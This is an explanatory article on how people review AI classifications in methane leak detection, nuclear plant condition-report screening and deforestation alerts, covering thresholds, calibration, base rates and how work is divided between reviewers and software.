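# Human Review of AI Classifications in Environmental and Safety Decisions

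## How AI classification works and where people check it

In human review of AI classifications, people check the classes that an AI system assigns to cases, either before or after an organisation acts on them. In environmental protection and industrial safety, the cases include satellite images, maintenance reports, camera footage and lists of sites to inspect, and the class determines whether anyone investigates, repairs or stops something. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection*, a survey for the Environmental Council of the States, Henderson (2026) counts at least 36 US states and the District of Columbia whose environmental agencies are preparing for AI or already using it. Uses she describes include comparing satellite images over time and estimating from a facility's compliance history how likely it is to break the rules, so that an agency knows where to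 send its inspectors.

A classifier is an AI system that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "serious" and "not serious". Most classifiers first compute a number for the case, called its score. A rule then compares the score with a cut-off, called the threshold, and picks an action. The threshold affects which cases a reviewer sees at least as much as the quality of the scores does, though discussion of such systems tends to focus on the scores.

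### From a case to a score to an action

One use of AI classification is detecting methane leaks. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, records sunlight reflected from the ground in 285 narrow wavelength bands. Methane absorbs some of those wavelengths, so a leak leaves a faint mark in the data. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that searches for this mark in stages. Software reduces the 285 bands to a single map of estimated excess methane. A group of neural networks, trained on plumes that analysts outlined by hand, gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The system then groups touching pixels with values above 0.5 into one candidate plume.

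Many candidates are not methane, because roads, solar panels and desert dunes can produce a similar signal. A second calculation compares the light inside the candidate's outline with light from similar ground just outside it, and scores how far the difference departs from methane's known absorption pattern. A lower score means a closer match, and the system alerts the analysts when the score is below 0.3. Scores between 0.3 and 0.5 include both real leaks and false detections, which a person with enough time can tell apart. When the team searched two years of old images, it ignored everything above 0.5. In a test on 3,175 scenes, every candidate below 0.3 was a real source, excluding the very smallest. In the first three months of daily use, 43 of 46 alerts were real; the analysts judged one false and were unsure about two.

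The 0.3 threshold reflects a choice about how many mistakes of each kind to accept, not a change in the gas at that value. Organisations can make this choice in several ways.

The safety example starts with condition reports, which workers at US nuclear plants write whenever they notice something amiss. The plant must promptly find and fix any "condition adverse to quality", meaning a deficiency that could affect safety, the environment or the running of the plant. The reports range from a crack in a sidewalk to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a description from NEI, the industry's trade association. A single plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to Jensen Hughes, a consultancy. At most plants, people have screened them all by hand.

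*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains how software turns such a report into a number. The simplest method counts words. A report that contains "failed" twice and "valve" once probably concerns equipment. Better methods represent each word by a string of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that "pump" and "seal" get similar numbers and "dog" gets very different ones. A model trained on years of old reports and the screeners' decisions about them then produces a probability for the new report. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, presents software from Idaho National Laboratory that does this for the question of whether a report is a condition adverse to quality. The model might give a probability of 70%, but EPRI points out that a plant's record system usually has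 room only for a yes or no. A threshold converts the probability into one of these, and the record doesn't show how uncertain the model was unless someone also stores the probability.

The AI attaches a confidence score to each answer. The score is calibrated if answers given at 95% are right 95% of the time. EPRI warns that scores in actual use are almost always miscalibrated, because incoming reports differ from those in the training data. The difference can grow through drift, which is the engineers' term for changes in equipment, procedures, or the plant's definition of a class.

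Some classifiers give a label without a score. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early example, a language model instructed to label each report as a safety event or not. After reviewing some false alarms, the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that a very low potential for harm should not count. This moved the cut-off, as changing a numerical threshold would, but there is no number to show how far.

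A classifier is also limited to the information in its inputs. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trained one model to detect trouble in a simulated reactor's pumps and another to tell six pump faults apart (*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, 2025). Both performed well on those faults but worse on a simulated heat exchanger tube leak, because their seven input readings did not capture that kind of fault.

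### Ten thousand reports

In an invented example with round numbers, a classifier sorts 10,000 reports, roughly a year's worth at one plant, and 200 of them are serious. It flags 95% of the serious reports for attention and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged.

| | Serious | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

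The 10 serious reports that the classifier does not flag are misses, or false negatives. The 980 harmless ones that it flags are false alarms, or false positives. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of serious reports that the classifier flags, here 190 out of 200, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are serious, here 190 out of 1,170, or about 16%. About five out of six flagged reports are harmless, so high recall does not mean that a flagged report is probably serious.

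The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are serious, which is 2% here. Harmless reports outnumber serious ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The same classifier would have a precision of 70% if 2,000 of the 10,000 reports were serious, but under 2% if only 20 were. EPRI puts the usual split of reports by severity at about 80%, 19% and 1%, so a low base rate is realistic for the most serious class. Methane leaks are rarer still globally, and Růžička and colleagues note that a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce more false alarms than true plumes.

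Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. The classifier in the table classifies 9,010 reports correctly, or 90%. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 98% right but miss every serious report. For this reason, EPRI calls raw accuracy unusable as a measure for this work.

Real systems can perform worse than the invented one. The United Nations Environment Programme runs a methane alert service in which a classifier proposes plumes and analysts confirm them. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) tested the type of model the service uses on 200 full satellite scenes. The model detected 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms, so its recall was about 67% and its precision about 12%. The test has no equivalent of the 8,820 harmless reports in the table, because there is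 no natural way to count the places in an image where a model correctly marked nothing.

The classifier misses ten serious reports, which are among the 8,830 it doesn't flag, or about one in 883. Someone reading the unflagged reports in random order would go through about 800 harmless ones, on average, before finding the first serious one.

Every figure of this sort depends on a reference answer, the answer the tester treats as correct. For condition reports, it is usually what the screeners decided at the time. EPRI roughly estimates from experience that these manual decisions are right 95 to 99% of the time. Even at 99%, 10,000 reports would have 100 wrong reference answers, half as many as there are serious reports. For methane, the reference is an outline that an analyst drew. Bue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*,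 decided not to score outlines pixel by pixel because experts disagree about where a plume ends.

### Four places for a person to stand

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They expect organisations to divide the work. An operator may watch single outputs while an expert takes the borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. For a classifier, this means four positions, and the most important difference between them is which cells of the table have cases that reach a person.

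When the AI only advises and a person decides every case, someone sees all 10,000 reports, including every miss and false alarm. EPRI suggests that plants begin this way. The software proposes answers, screeners still review each report, and the answers they change show where they disagree with the software. One utility in EPRI's survey did this for about a year. Screeners are still unlikely to catch an error that the report gives no sign of, or one they would have made themselves. They are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer instead of checking for oneself. The ten misses carry the same "not serious" label as 8,820 reports that deserve it. Reviewing every report also saves little labour, which gives any organisation a reason to stop doing it.

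Checking only the flagged cases cuts the reading to 1,170 reports. The reviewer can catch all 980 false alarms but none of the ten misses, because the model didn't flag them. The reviewer can also add a miss by wrongly rejecting one of the 190 correctly flagged reports. The UN service works roughly like this. An analyst marks the real plumes among the model's proposals and deletes the rest with one click, and further checks follow before the UN notifies a government or an operator. Růžička and colleagues report that the system processed about 25,000 scenes in eleven months, which led to 2,851 verified leaks and 834 notifications. Those totals don't show how many leaks the model missed. Unlike a reviewer who receives only a list of flagged reports, the UN analysts can see the whole scene and draw outlines by hand.

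People can remove false alarms at this stage but cannot restore cases the classifier missed, so it makes sense to let the classifier flag uncertain cases too. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) recommends its model's more sensitive setting wherever manual review follows. In that setting, the model found 21 of 22 reference plumes and raised 8 false alarms, few enough for people to inspect.

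An organisation can instead let the software settle the cases with confident scores and hand people only those in between, like the methane candidates from 0.3 to 0.5. The utility that had spent a year on advice alone went on to this, with about 10% of reports skipping the screening committee at first. Reviewers here see the errors that lie close to the threshold. They do not see confident errors in either direction: a serious report with a score near zero closes by itself, and a harmless one with a very high score sets off work that nobody questioned. How many of the ten misses would escape depends on their scores, which the table does not give. It also depends on calibration. EPRI cautions that tuning a model for the greatest accuracy can push its scores towards 0% and 100%, and this adds to the errors that look certain. (Readers of EPRI's guide should know that it applies "false positive"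 to any record the software processed wrongly on its own, which may well be a miss in the sense used here.)

After the system has acted, people can audit it by drawing a random audit sample, which includes cases no person has seen, and classifying those cases again. EPRI advises mixing the sampled reports into the normal screening queue so that the reviewer does not know which they are. If the AI's answer is also hidden, this is an independent review, because that answer cannot influence the reviewer's judgement. An audit can find any kind of error, including a confident miss, but only in the cases it draws, and often too late to change what happened in them. With ten misses among 8,830 unflagged reports, a random draw of 500 would contain none of them more often than not. Audits are better at showing how a system behaves over months, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a separate layer of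 oversight from correcting single outputs.

### What makes these decisions high-stakes

Laws have their own definitions of "high-impact" AI. Here, a classification is high-stakes when the harm from an error comes late, affects many people or cannot be undone, and when the true answer may never be known. These features matter for review because they prevent people from discovering mistakes in the usual ways.

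Reviewers can usually identify a false alarm soon after they look at it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's analysts took about ten minutes on average to reject a false methane alert. A missed problem is harder to discover. If the software sets aside a report about a worn valve, the valve may fail months later, and someone would have to search the old files to connect the two. EPRI lists repeat events and equipment degradation among the consequences of a wrongly processed report. A missed methane release may not even cause a failure that anyone could trace. The gas can't be recovered, it adds slightly to global warming, and no particular victim is likely to complain.

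A later check does not always show whether a detection was correct. EMIT recorded a very large leak on 21 February 2026, the system detected it on the 24th, and another satellite observed the site on the 27th and found no plume. Růžička and colleagues infer that the leak had stopped, which is reasonable given how strong the first signal was. If the first signal had been doubtful, the same follow-up could not have shown whether the leak was real, because there would be no plume either after a leak had ended or after a false alarm.

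Their search of two years of old images shows that reviewers often cannot settle whether a detection is a real leak. The first human reviewer had not marked 247 of the system's most confident detections. The team accepted 157 of these as real leaks, rejected 37 for lack of evidence, and could neither confirm nor rule out the other 53. A rejection often doesn't prove that there was no leak, because reviewers tend to reject signals in wilderness with no visible equipment, and new construction or a pipeline leak occasionally produces such a signal. Batchu and colleagues (2026), in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, had the same difficulty when they ran a different model on 20,000 scenes to estimate its false alarms. The model marked 1,513 plumes. The team judged 355 of them likely to be genuine and could not confirm the other 1,158, and no verified set of emission-free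 scenes exists to check them against. They counted all 1,158 as false alarms and called the result an upper limit.

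## Deciding which cases a person sees

At a typical US nuclear plant, condition reports go to a screening committee, which NEI describes as a team of senior staff from several disciplines. One plant in EPRI's 2022 survey had five or six people screening reports four times a week, with another 20 to 30 contributing. The plant spent $1.01 million a year screening about 9,000 reports, or about $112 each. Most reports turn out to be minor, so a plant can save money by letting software settle some of them, provided the plant can tell which ones the software can safely handle.

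### From report to committee, or past it

A worker writes a report and a supervisor checks it. The committee then decides whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality, how severe the problem is, which group should handle it and what work should follow. A group of managers reviews the results.

Screening software scores the report before it reaches the committee. MIRACLE, for example, scores only whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality. In a product listing, Krome and colleagues say it could save a plant the cost of several full-time staff and performs 5% better than competing products, but they name neither the measure nor the competitors. A report can skip the committee only if every field the committee would fill in already has an answer. One utility in EPRI's survey trained separate models for severity, the responsible group (one of about 325) and the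 follow-up work.

EPRI suggests that plants write rules to send certain reports to a person however high their score, such as those that mention safety culture or come from auditors. It expects most plants to have people review the most serious reports too. It also recommends a separate check for reports unlike anything in the training data, because a model can misclassify those with high confidence.

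If reports pass these checks and score above the threshold, the software fills in the fields and the reports skip the committee, except for a random few that people still screen to check the system. The committee screens all other reports as before. At the utility with the separate models, automated reports go straight to the managers' review, where someone could still spot a mistake, but the managers receive a completed record and nobody has asked them to screen it from the beginning.

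By the time of the survey, about 20% of that utility's reports skipped the committee. EPRI says the software's severity decisions on those reports were 100% accurate, but also that specific quality-control methods were not apparent in any of the systems it surveyed. The figure may therefore mean only that nobody had noticed an error.

The plant with the $112 reports instead has software propose answers for every report and staff correct the exceptions, which allowed it to drop the committee meeting. EPRI puts the new cost at about $13 a report. That is close to the software's annual fee of $125,000 divided by 9,000 reports, so it seems to leave out the time staff still spend. A third utility built a pilot with its own data scientists, reached about 79% accuracy and decided that this was too low to automate anything.

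### The threshold rule

EPRI derives the threshold from money. A correct automation saves the cost of screening the report by hand, while a wrong one has a cost of its own. If the software's answer is right with probability p, automation pays on average when

p × value of a correct automation > (1 − p) × cost of an error,

which rearranges to

p > cost of an error / (value of a correct automation + cost of an error).

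In EPRI's example, a plant gains $100 for each report it automates correctly and loses $2,400 for each error. The threshold is therefore 2,400 / 2,500, or 96%. If the plant automates 100 reports that each have a 96% chance of being right, it gains $9,600 from the 96 correct ones and loses $9,600 on the other four. With 100 reports at 95%, it gains $9,500 and loses $12,000.

The threshold depends heavily on what an error costs. If an error costs $1,000,000, the threshold becomes 1,000,000 / 1,000,100, or 99.99%. A plant that kept the 96% threshold would save $9,600 but lose $4 million on those four errors.

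Because EPRI's "false positive" covers any wrongly automated record, the formula gives the same weight to two very different mistakes. Treating a harmless report as serious wastes some staff time, while treating a serious one as harmless can lead to equipment failure. A plant could reasonably use a threshold of 96% for automatically sending reports to be investigated and one much closer to 99.99% for automatically setting them aside.

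According to EPRI, plants usually count only an error's direct costs, such as reclassifying the report and misdirecting some work. EPRI justifies this by saying that plants should keep errors rare enough to avoid the larger costs, which include losing the regulator's confidence. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the plant leaves out the larger costs on the expectation that a strict threshold will prevent them, then uses the smaller figure to calculate a less strict threshold.

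Nuclearn, a company that sells screening software to nuclear plants, prepared the guide for EPRI under contract, and the guide advises plants to consider hiring an experienced vendor. The guide's algebra is correct, but much of its evidence on costs and error rates is anecdotal, so Nuclearn's commercial interests matter more there.

### Miscalibrated scores and compounding errors

The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but the software supplies only a score. If the score is miscalibrated, following the rule can lead to automation that loses money. Suppose reports with a score of 96% are right 90% of the time. Automating a batch of 100 then gains $9,000 and loses $24,000.

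When errors are expensive, a tiny miscalibration matters. If each error costs $1,000,000, 10,000 automations that are right 99.99% of the time roughly break even, with one error and about $1 million in savings. If they are right only 99.9% of the time, the ten errors cost $10 million. To tell these two rates apart, a plant would have to recheck roughly a full year of reports, which is the work it hoped to avoid. EPRI therefore advises plants to start well above the calculated threshold and lower it as evidence accumulates. It adds that one conspicuous mistake can destroy trust in the system even if the savings would have covered its cost.

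Engineers can recalibrate a score by grouping old cases with similar scores, finding the share of correct answers in each group, and using that share in place of the original score. This matters especially for language models, whose score may be just a number the model writes when asked. De Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, started with yes-or-no labels at Ontario Power Generation and later asked GPT-4 for a safety score as well. GPT-4 answered only in multiples of 0.1, which left few possible thresholds. When they asked for a score out of 100 and gave examples such as 53 and 14, the scores spread out and they could set the threshold more finely. But a report scored 53 isn't necessarily safety-related 53% of the time.

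With a threshold of 70, the Ontario model found 78% of the safety-related reports and correctly cleared 77% of the others. The last version without a score had found 89% of the safety-related reports. Missing 22% of them would be far too much if the software closed reports on its own, but the researchers intended it to support manual review.

Errors also compound across fields. If each field is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 86% of records with three automated fields have no errors. With ten fields, the share falls to about 60% (0.95^10). For 96% of ten-field records to be entirely right, each field would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

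Errors in different fields may not be independent. A confusing report could go wrong in several fields at once, which would leave more of the other reports without errors. At the plant with 9,000 reports, however, multiplying the accuracy rates for each field works well. Its software was right 96.9% of the time on whether a report described a condition adverse to quality and 83.1% of the time on severity. The product is 80.5%, close to the 80.0% of reports on which the software got both right. Some of these errors matter more than others. A report sent to the wrong maintenance team will probably reach the right one, while a report with the wrong severity may get no attention.

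### Manual screening also errs

Some plant staff object to any automation that could get a report wrong. EPRI calls this unrealistic because the people who screen reports now also get some wrong. It estimates from experience that manual error rates are 1–2% for highly important fields and over 25% for trend codes, the labels that help a plant find patterns across many reports. Different people classify the same report differently, and some errors are typing mistakes. NEI also says a review can vary with the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the issue.

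The argument for automation is strong for trend codes, because mistakes do little harm and people assign the codes inconsistently. One utility has let software assign all its codes since mid-2019. Automation can also help with serious reports if the committee uses the time saved to discuss them. EPRI says some plants will do this rather than reduce the total work.

Human error also changes the threshold. EPRI says that the value of correctly automating a decision should include the cost of the mistakes people would have made, although its worked example uses a flat $100 for that value. The table adds the cost of human mistakes, assuming that screeners get 1% of reports wrong and that their errors cost as much as the software's.

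| Cost of one error | Threshold if screeners never err | Threshold if screeners err on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| $100,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% |

In the last row, the expected cost of errors from manual screening is $10,000 a report, which makes the $100 of labour almost irrelevant. When expected error costs are this high, the choice depends mainly on whether people or software make fewer mistakes on that kind of report.

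The 1% is an anecdotal average across all reports, though, and the plant needs the human error rate on the reports it might automate, which are those the software is most confident about. People probably find many of these easy too. If screeners err on only 0.1% of them, the threshold in the last row goes back up to 99.9%. The screeners' past decisions also serve as the reference answers, so a mistake they make consistently will count as correct.

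### Measuring people at each level of AI confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) offers a way to measure what EPRI's rule lacks. It studies fact-checking, in which people decide whether a statement is true or false. The method centres on a curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the statement is true.

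If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, its accuracy is easy to work out. When it gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, it should answer "true" and will be right 90% of the time. When it gives a statement a 20% chance, it should answer "false" and will be right 80% of the time. The designer compares this accuracy with V(x), automates the cases where the AI is more accurate, and gives the rest to people.

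The designer can also use the curve to decide whether to tell people the AI's prediction. Suppose some statements have a 40% chance of being true and an equal number have a 60% chance. The designer can reveal which is which or describe them all as 50%. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), people's average accuracy at 40% and 60% is at least as high as their accuracy at 50%, so it is better to reveal the exact figure. This assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or how the designer chose the cases. If that holds, the designer can use one experiment to predict the results of policies that nobody has tried.

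The researchers ran the experiment in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, made without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities by dividing GPT-4o's scores into 200 groups and counting the true statements in each.

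People with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but the gap varied widely with the AI's confidence. When the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. People's accuracy was an approximately convex function of the AI's estimate, so the best policy was to automate cases outside the 33–69% range and give the rest to people along with the AI's prediction.

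In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others on new participants. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the automated answers, and of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People, with the exact prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough predictions | 72.5% |
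| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with its prediction | 74.9% |

All five tested policies had accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of what was predicted from the first stage. The policy expected to do best did, but most of its advantage came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's prediction on uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI's prediction helped much more when people decided every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

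People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI's prediction too little weight would add 0.1. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, but this harmed their judgement only modestly. Agarwal and other colleagues had earlier found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. A committee of experienced plant staff may be more like the radiologists.

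The 2026 version adds an estimate for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would now send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's, because the researchers ran no new experiment with people. Of 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

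### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

The policy maximises the number of right answers, so it treats calling a true statement false as being as bad as calling a false one true. That would be dangerous for condition reports, because the 33% limit would let software set aside a report with a 30% chance of being serious. Among 100 such reports, the software would be right about 70 and miss about 30 serious problems. Judged on accuracy alone, it would beat screeners who got 65 right, even if those screeners caught every serious problem and all their errors were false alarms.

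The limits change when the costs are unequal. If a review costs $100, a miss costs $1,000,000 and a reviewer would catch the problem, setting a report aside without review saves money only when its chance of being serious is below 0.01%, which is the 99.99% threshold again. A false alarm causes only some unnecessary work, so the software can send reports for investigation with much less certainty. People would then review everything that is probably harmless but not quite safe to ignore, instead of the cases near 50%. How much work this saves depends on how many reports the model can reliably place below 0.01%.

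Agarwal and colleagues note that their method works for other goals, so a plant could in principle measure how often its screeners miss serious reports at each score and weight those misses by the harm they cause. The obstacle is that this takes many reports. To get 100 serious reports from those with a 1% chance of being serious, a plant would need about 10,000, and many more at lower scores.

Two other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to screening. Participants learned the right answer within moments, whereas a screener may never learn it. The AI's judgements and people's unaided ones were only weakly correlated, so people often had information the AI lacked. A screening model is trained on screeners' own decisions and uses the same text, so it is more likely to make the same mistakes. Dividing cases by whether people or the AI judge them better still seems to me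 the right starting point for plants, but the 33–69% range does not apply to them.

A classifier designed to avoid misses may save reviewers little work, as a small example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows. Homiack, in *Advancing NRC Event Analysis*, describes a classifier that picks out event reports in which human performance played a part. Of the 137 reports that staff review in an average year, it would set aside 23, reducing the work by 17%, and leave 114 for people. The 23 would include two of the year's 45 relevant reports, and 71 of the 114 would be false alarms.

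Homiack considers two misses acceptable. By EPRI's reasoning, 21 correct automations justify two errors only if a miss costs less than about ten and a half times as much as a review. A miss may well cost less than that here, because the plants have already reported these events to the regulator and a miss mainly leaves a gap in the analysis. Missing a report about a failing safety valve would cost more than that.

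### What plants do in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear plants now use AI for many tasks, but there is little public data on how many condition reports skip human screening. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations*, which draws on a utility survey completed in February 2026, tracks more than 60 AI deployments at over ten US nuclear operators, including some for corrective action. About 60% of the deployments are in active use but have no measured operating benefit. ScottMadden, a consultancy that advises these operators, argues that plants should ask whether every report needs to reach the screening committee, rather than how AI can speed up the committee's work. It does not give the share of reports that already bypass the committee.

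Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) suggests that such automation is not yet routine. It gives mobile tools for carrying out jobs and software for planning maintenance as examples of what the industry currently uses to manage work. It mentions automation of corrective action programmes under recent research, although a few utilities in EPRI's survey were already using it.

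The expected savings are large enough to keep plants interested. In *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024) estimate that screening costs $1.53 million a year for each reactor unit and that AI could save $0.88 million (57.6%) of that. These figures are based on estimates of the staff time for each step, so they are potential savings, not results from a plant. The researchers consider classification closer to ready than uses such as generating text, but they list sparse and inconsistent labels among the remaining problems.

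Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, a marketing page, bases its estimate on about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of manual screening for each, and software that screens half of them. That would save roughly 1,800 hours of manual screening a year. The 50% is an assumption, well above the 20% that EPRI found at one utility in 2022, and the page gives no error rate for the reports that the software would screen alone.

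## Confirming what the AI flags

Organisations rarely let software act alone when an error could send armed police to a school or get a company wrongly accused of a large gas leak. Most often, the AI flags cases and a person confirms or rejects each one before anyone acts. Methane alerts from the United Nations, deforestation alerts in Brazil and gun alerts in US schools all work this way, although the UN's reviewers may have several days and those checking gun alerts have a minute or two.

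A flagged case can still go wrong in three ways. The reviewer may confirm a false alarm, reject a serious case, or make the right decision but not have it reach the people who must act on it.

### What a reviewer can change

In the invented example of 10,000 reports, the classifier flagged 190 of the 200 serious reports and 980 harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table shows the result if two such reviewers must both confirm a report and their mistakes are unrelated.

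| | Serious reports acted on | Harmless reports acted on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 190 | 980 | 16% | 95% |
| One reviewer confirms | 171 | 49 | 78% | 86% |
| Two reviewers must agree | 154 | 2 | 98% | 77% |

Precision rises because most flagged reports are harmless and the reviewer removes nearly all of those. Recall can only stay the same or fall:

recall after review = classifier's recall × share of serious flagged reports that reviewers confirm.

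The ten reports that the classifier missed stay missed in every row. A single reviewer adds 19 misses, nearly twice the classifier's ten, and requiring two reviewers to agree adds 36 instead. Real reviewers look at the same evidence and probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second one would change the results less than the table suggests.

### Methane alerts from the United Nations

The UN's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) uses more than one classifier. The one Růžička and colleagues tested covers EMIT and two similar instruments, EnMAP and PRISMA. Another, MARS-S2L, covers the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which record far fewer wavelengths but together image the whole world every two days. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) explains that MARS-S2L compares each new image with the most similar cloud-free one from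 the previous three months, takes the wind into account and estimates the probability of a plume. The model processes about 50,000 images a month of more than 3,800 sites.

In a test on 43,529 images, 1,813 of which showed plumes, MARS-S2L found 79% of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8% of the other images. That is about 1,430 correct flags and 3,300 false alarms, a precision of 30%. The team chose to favour recall over precision. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.98 would cut the false alarms to about 420, but recall would fall to 58%, and analysts would never see about 380 of the plumes flagged at the lower threshold.

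The lower threshold creates a lot of review work. If plumes are as common in daily use as in the test, the model would flag about 5,500 images a month, or 1,100 for each of the five analysts that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues mention. When the team labelled images by hand to train the model, a single image could take them five minutes. At that pace, review would take each analyst about 90 hours a month, before any second check.

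Even if the model made no mistakes, someone would still have to work out whom to notify, because there is no complete, current database of who owns the world's oil and gas facilities.

Besides the model's outline, the analysts can see a map of estimated methane, an ordinary colour image, known oil and gas equipment, the wind, and earlier and later images of the same place. A real plume should start somewhere plausible and drift downwind, while a false signal from the ground tends to reappear in the same spot. At least two experts review each candidate independently, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance that the International Energy Agency wrote with the UN team. Růžička and colleagues add that a third expert must confirm any plume before the UN notifies anyone. Notifications usually go out between 24 hours and seven days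 after the satellite detects the plume.

For EMIT, EnMAP and PRISMA, Růžička and colleagues published what happened to the model's flags over the first eleven months.

| Instrument | Flags confirmed | Flags rejected | Flags not yet reviewed | Plumes only analysts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 12,469 | 81,900 | 707 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 14,066 | 18,507 | 248 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 2,203 | 12,371 | 121 |
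| All | 2,851 | 28,738 | 112,778 | 1,076 |

Analysts rejected about ten flags for every one they confirmed, and they had not yet looked at 78% of all flags. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press statement, says analysts verify every AI-flagged detection before a notification goes out. This covers only notifications, so there could still be a very long queue of unreviewed flags. Until someone reviews it, a real leak in that queue has the same practical result as one the AI missed.

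If real plumes were as common in the queue as among the reviewed flags, the queue would contain about 10,000 of them. The true number is probably far lower. An analyst can confirm one plume in a scene without clearing the other flags, so many of those remaining may be ones an analyst saw and didn't bother to delete. Růžička and colleagues suggest having software reject some of the queue automatically, which would save time but mean that no person reviews those flags.

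MARS analysts search the images themselves as well as checking the model's flags, which is how they found the 1,076 plumes in the last column. These make up 27% of all verified plumes, and an analyst who saw only the flags would have missed them. Of the three main kinds of source, the model did worst on coal mines, finding 63% of the known plumes compared with 79% for oil and gas and 81% for waste. Mines are often in mountains, where plumes have different shapes. UNRIC reports a similar result for MARS as a whole, with AI identifying 80–85% of confirmed detections before experts reviewed them.

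Wrong rejections don't appear in these figures, because a real leak that an analyst rejects counts as a false alarm. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's search of old images and *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* both suggest that experts do overlook real plumes. But those experts had failed to mark a plume, which is not quite the same as rejecting one that the AI had flagged.

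Rejecting a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, but one that passes all the checks could send an operator's staff to look for a leak that does not exist. The UN also publishes the emission and non-confidential details of its source thirty days after the notification, so the error could harm the operator's reputation. It is hard to tell how often false alarms pass all the checks, partly because governments and companies answered only about 12% of notifications in 2025, and partly because a real leak may have stopped before a crew arrives.

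### Deforestation alerts in Brazil

MapBiomas Alerta collects deforestation alerts from several systems that monitor Brazil by satellite. Not all of these systems are fully automatic. MapBiomas Alerta checks the alerts before publishing them. Environmental agencies can use the published alerts to decide where to enforce the law, and banks can use them to check a farm before lending to it.

MapBiomas, the network of organisations that runs the service, describes three stages. Software first removes alerts that overlap with ones already published, and trained analysts inspect the rest using monthly satellite images. The sharper of their two image sources shows details about 3.7 metres across. When they confirm an alert, they choose before-and-after images that also show the surrounding land. A technician then redraws the boundary of the cleared area and can still reject the alert. Finally,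 a supervisor for the biome, such as the Amazon or the Cerrado savanna, audits the redrawn alert.

Anyone who rejects an alert records why. Common reasons are that the trees were a planted crop, the land was already farmed, or the vegetation had only changed with the season. These records can show which kinds of harmless change cause the most false alarms, and so which part of a detection system needs work. The one-click deletion in MARS is quicker but doesn't record why a flag was rejected.

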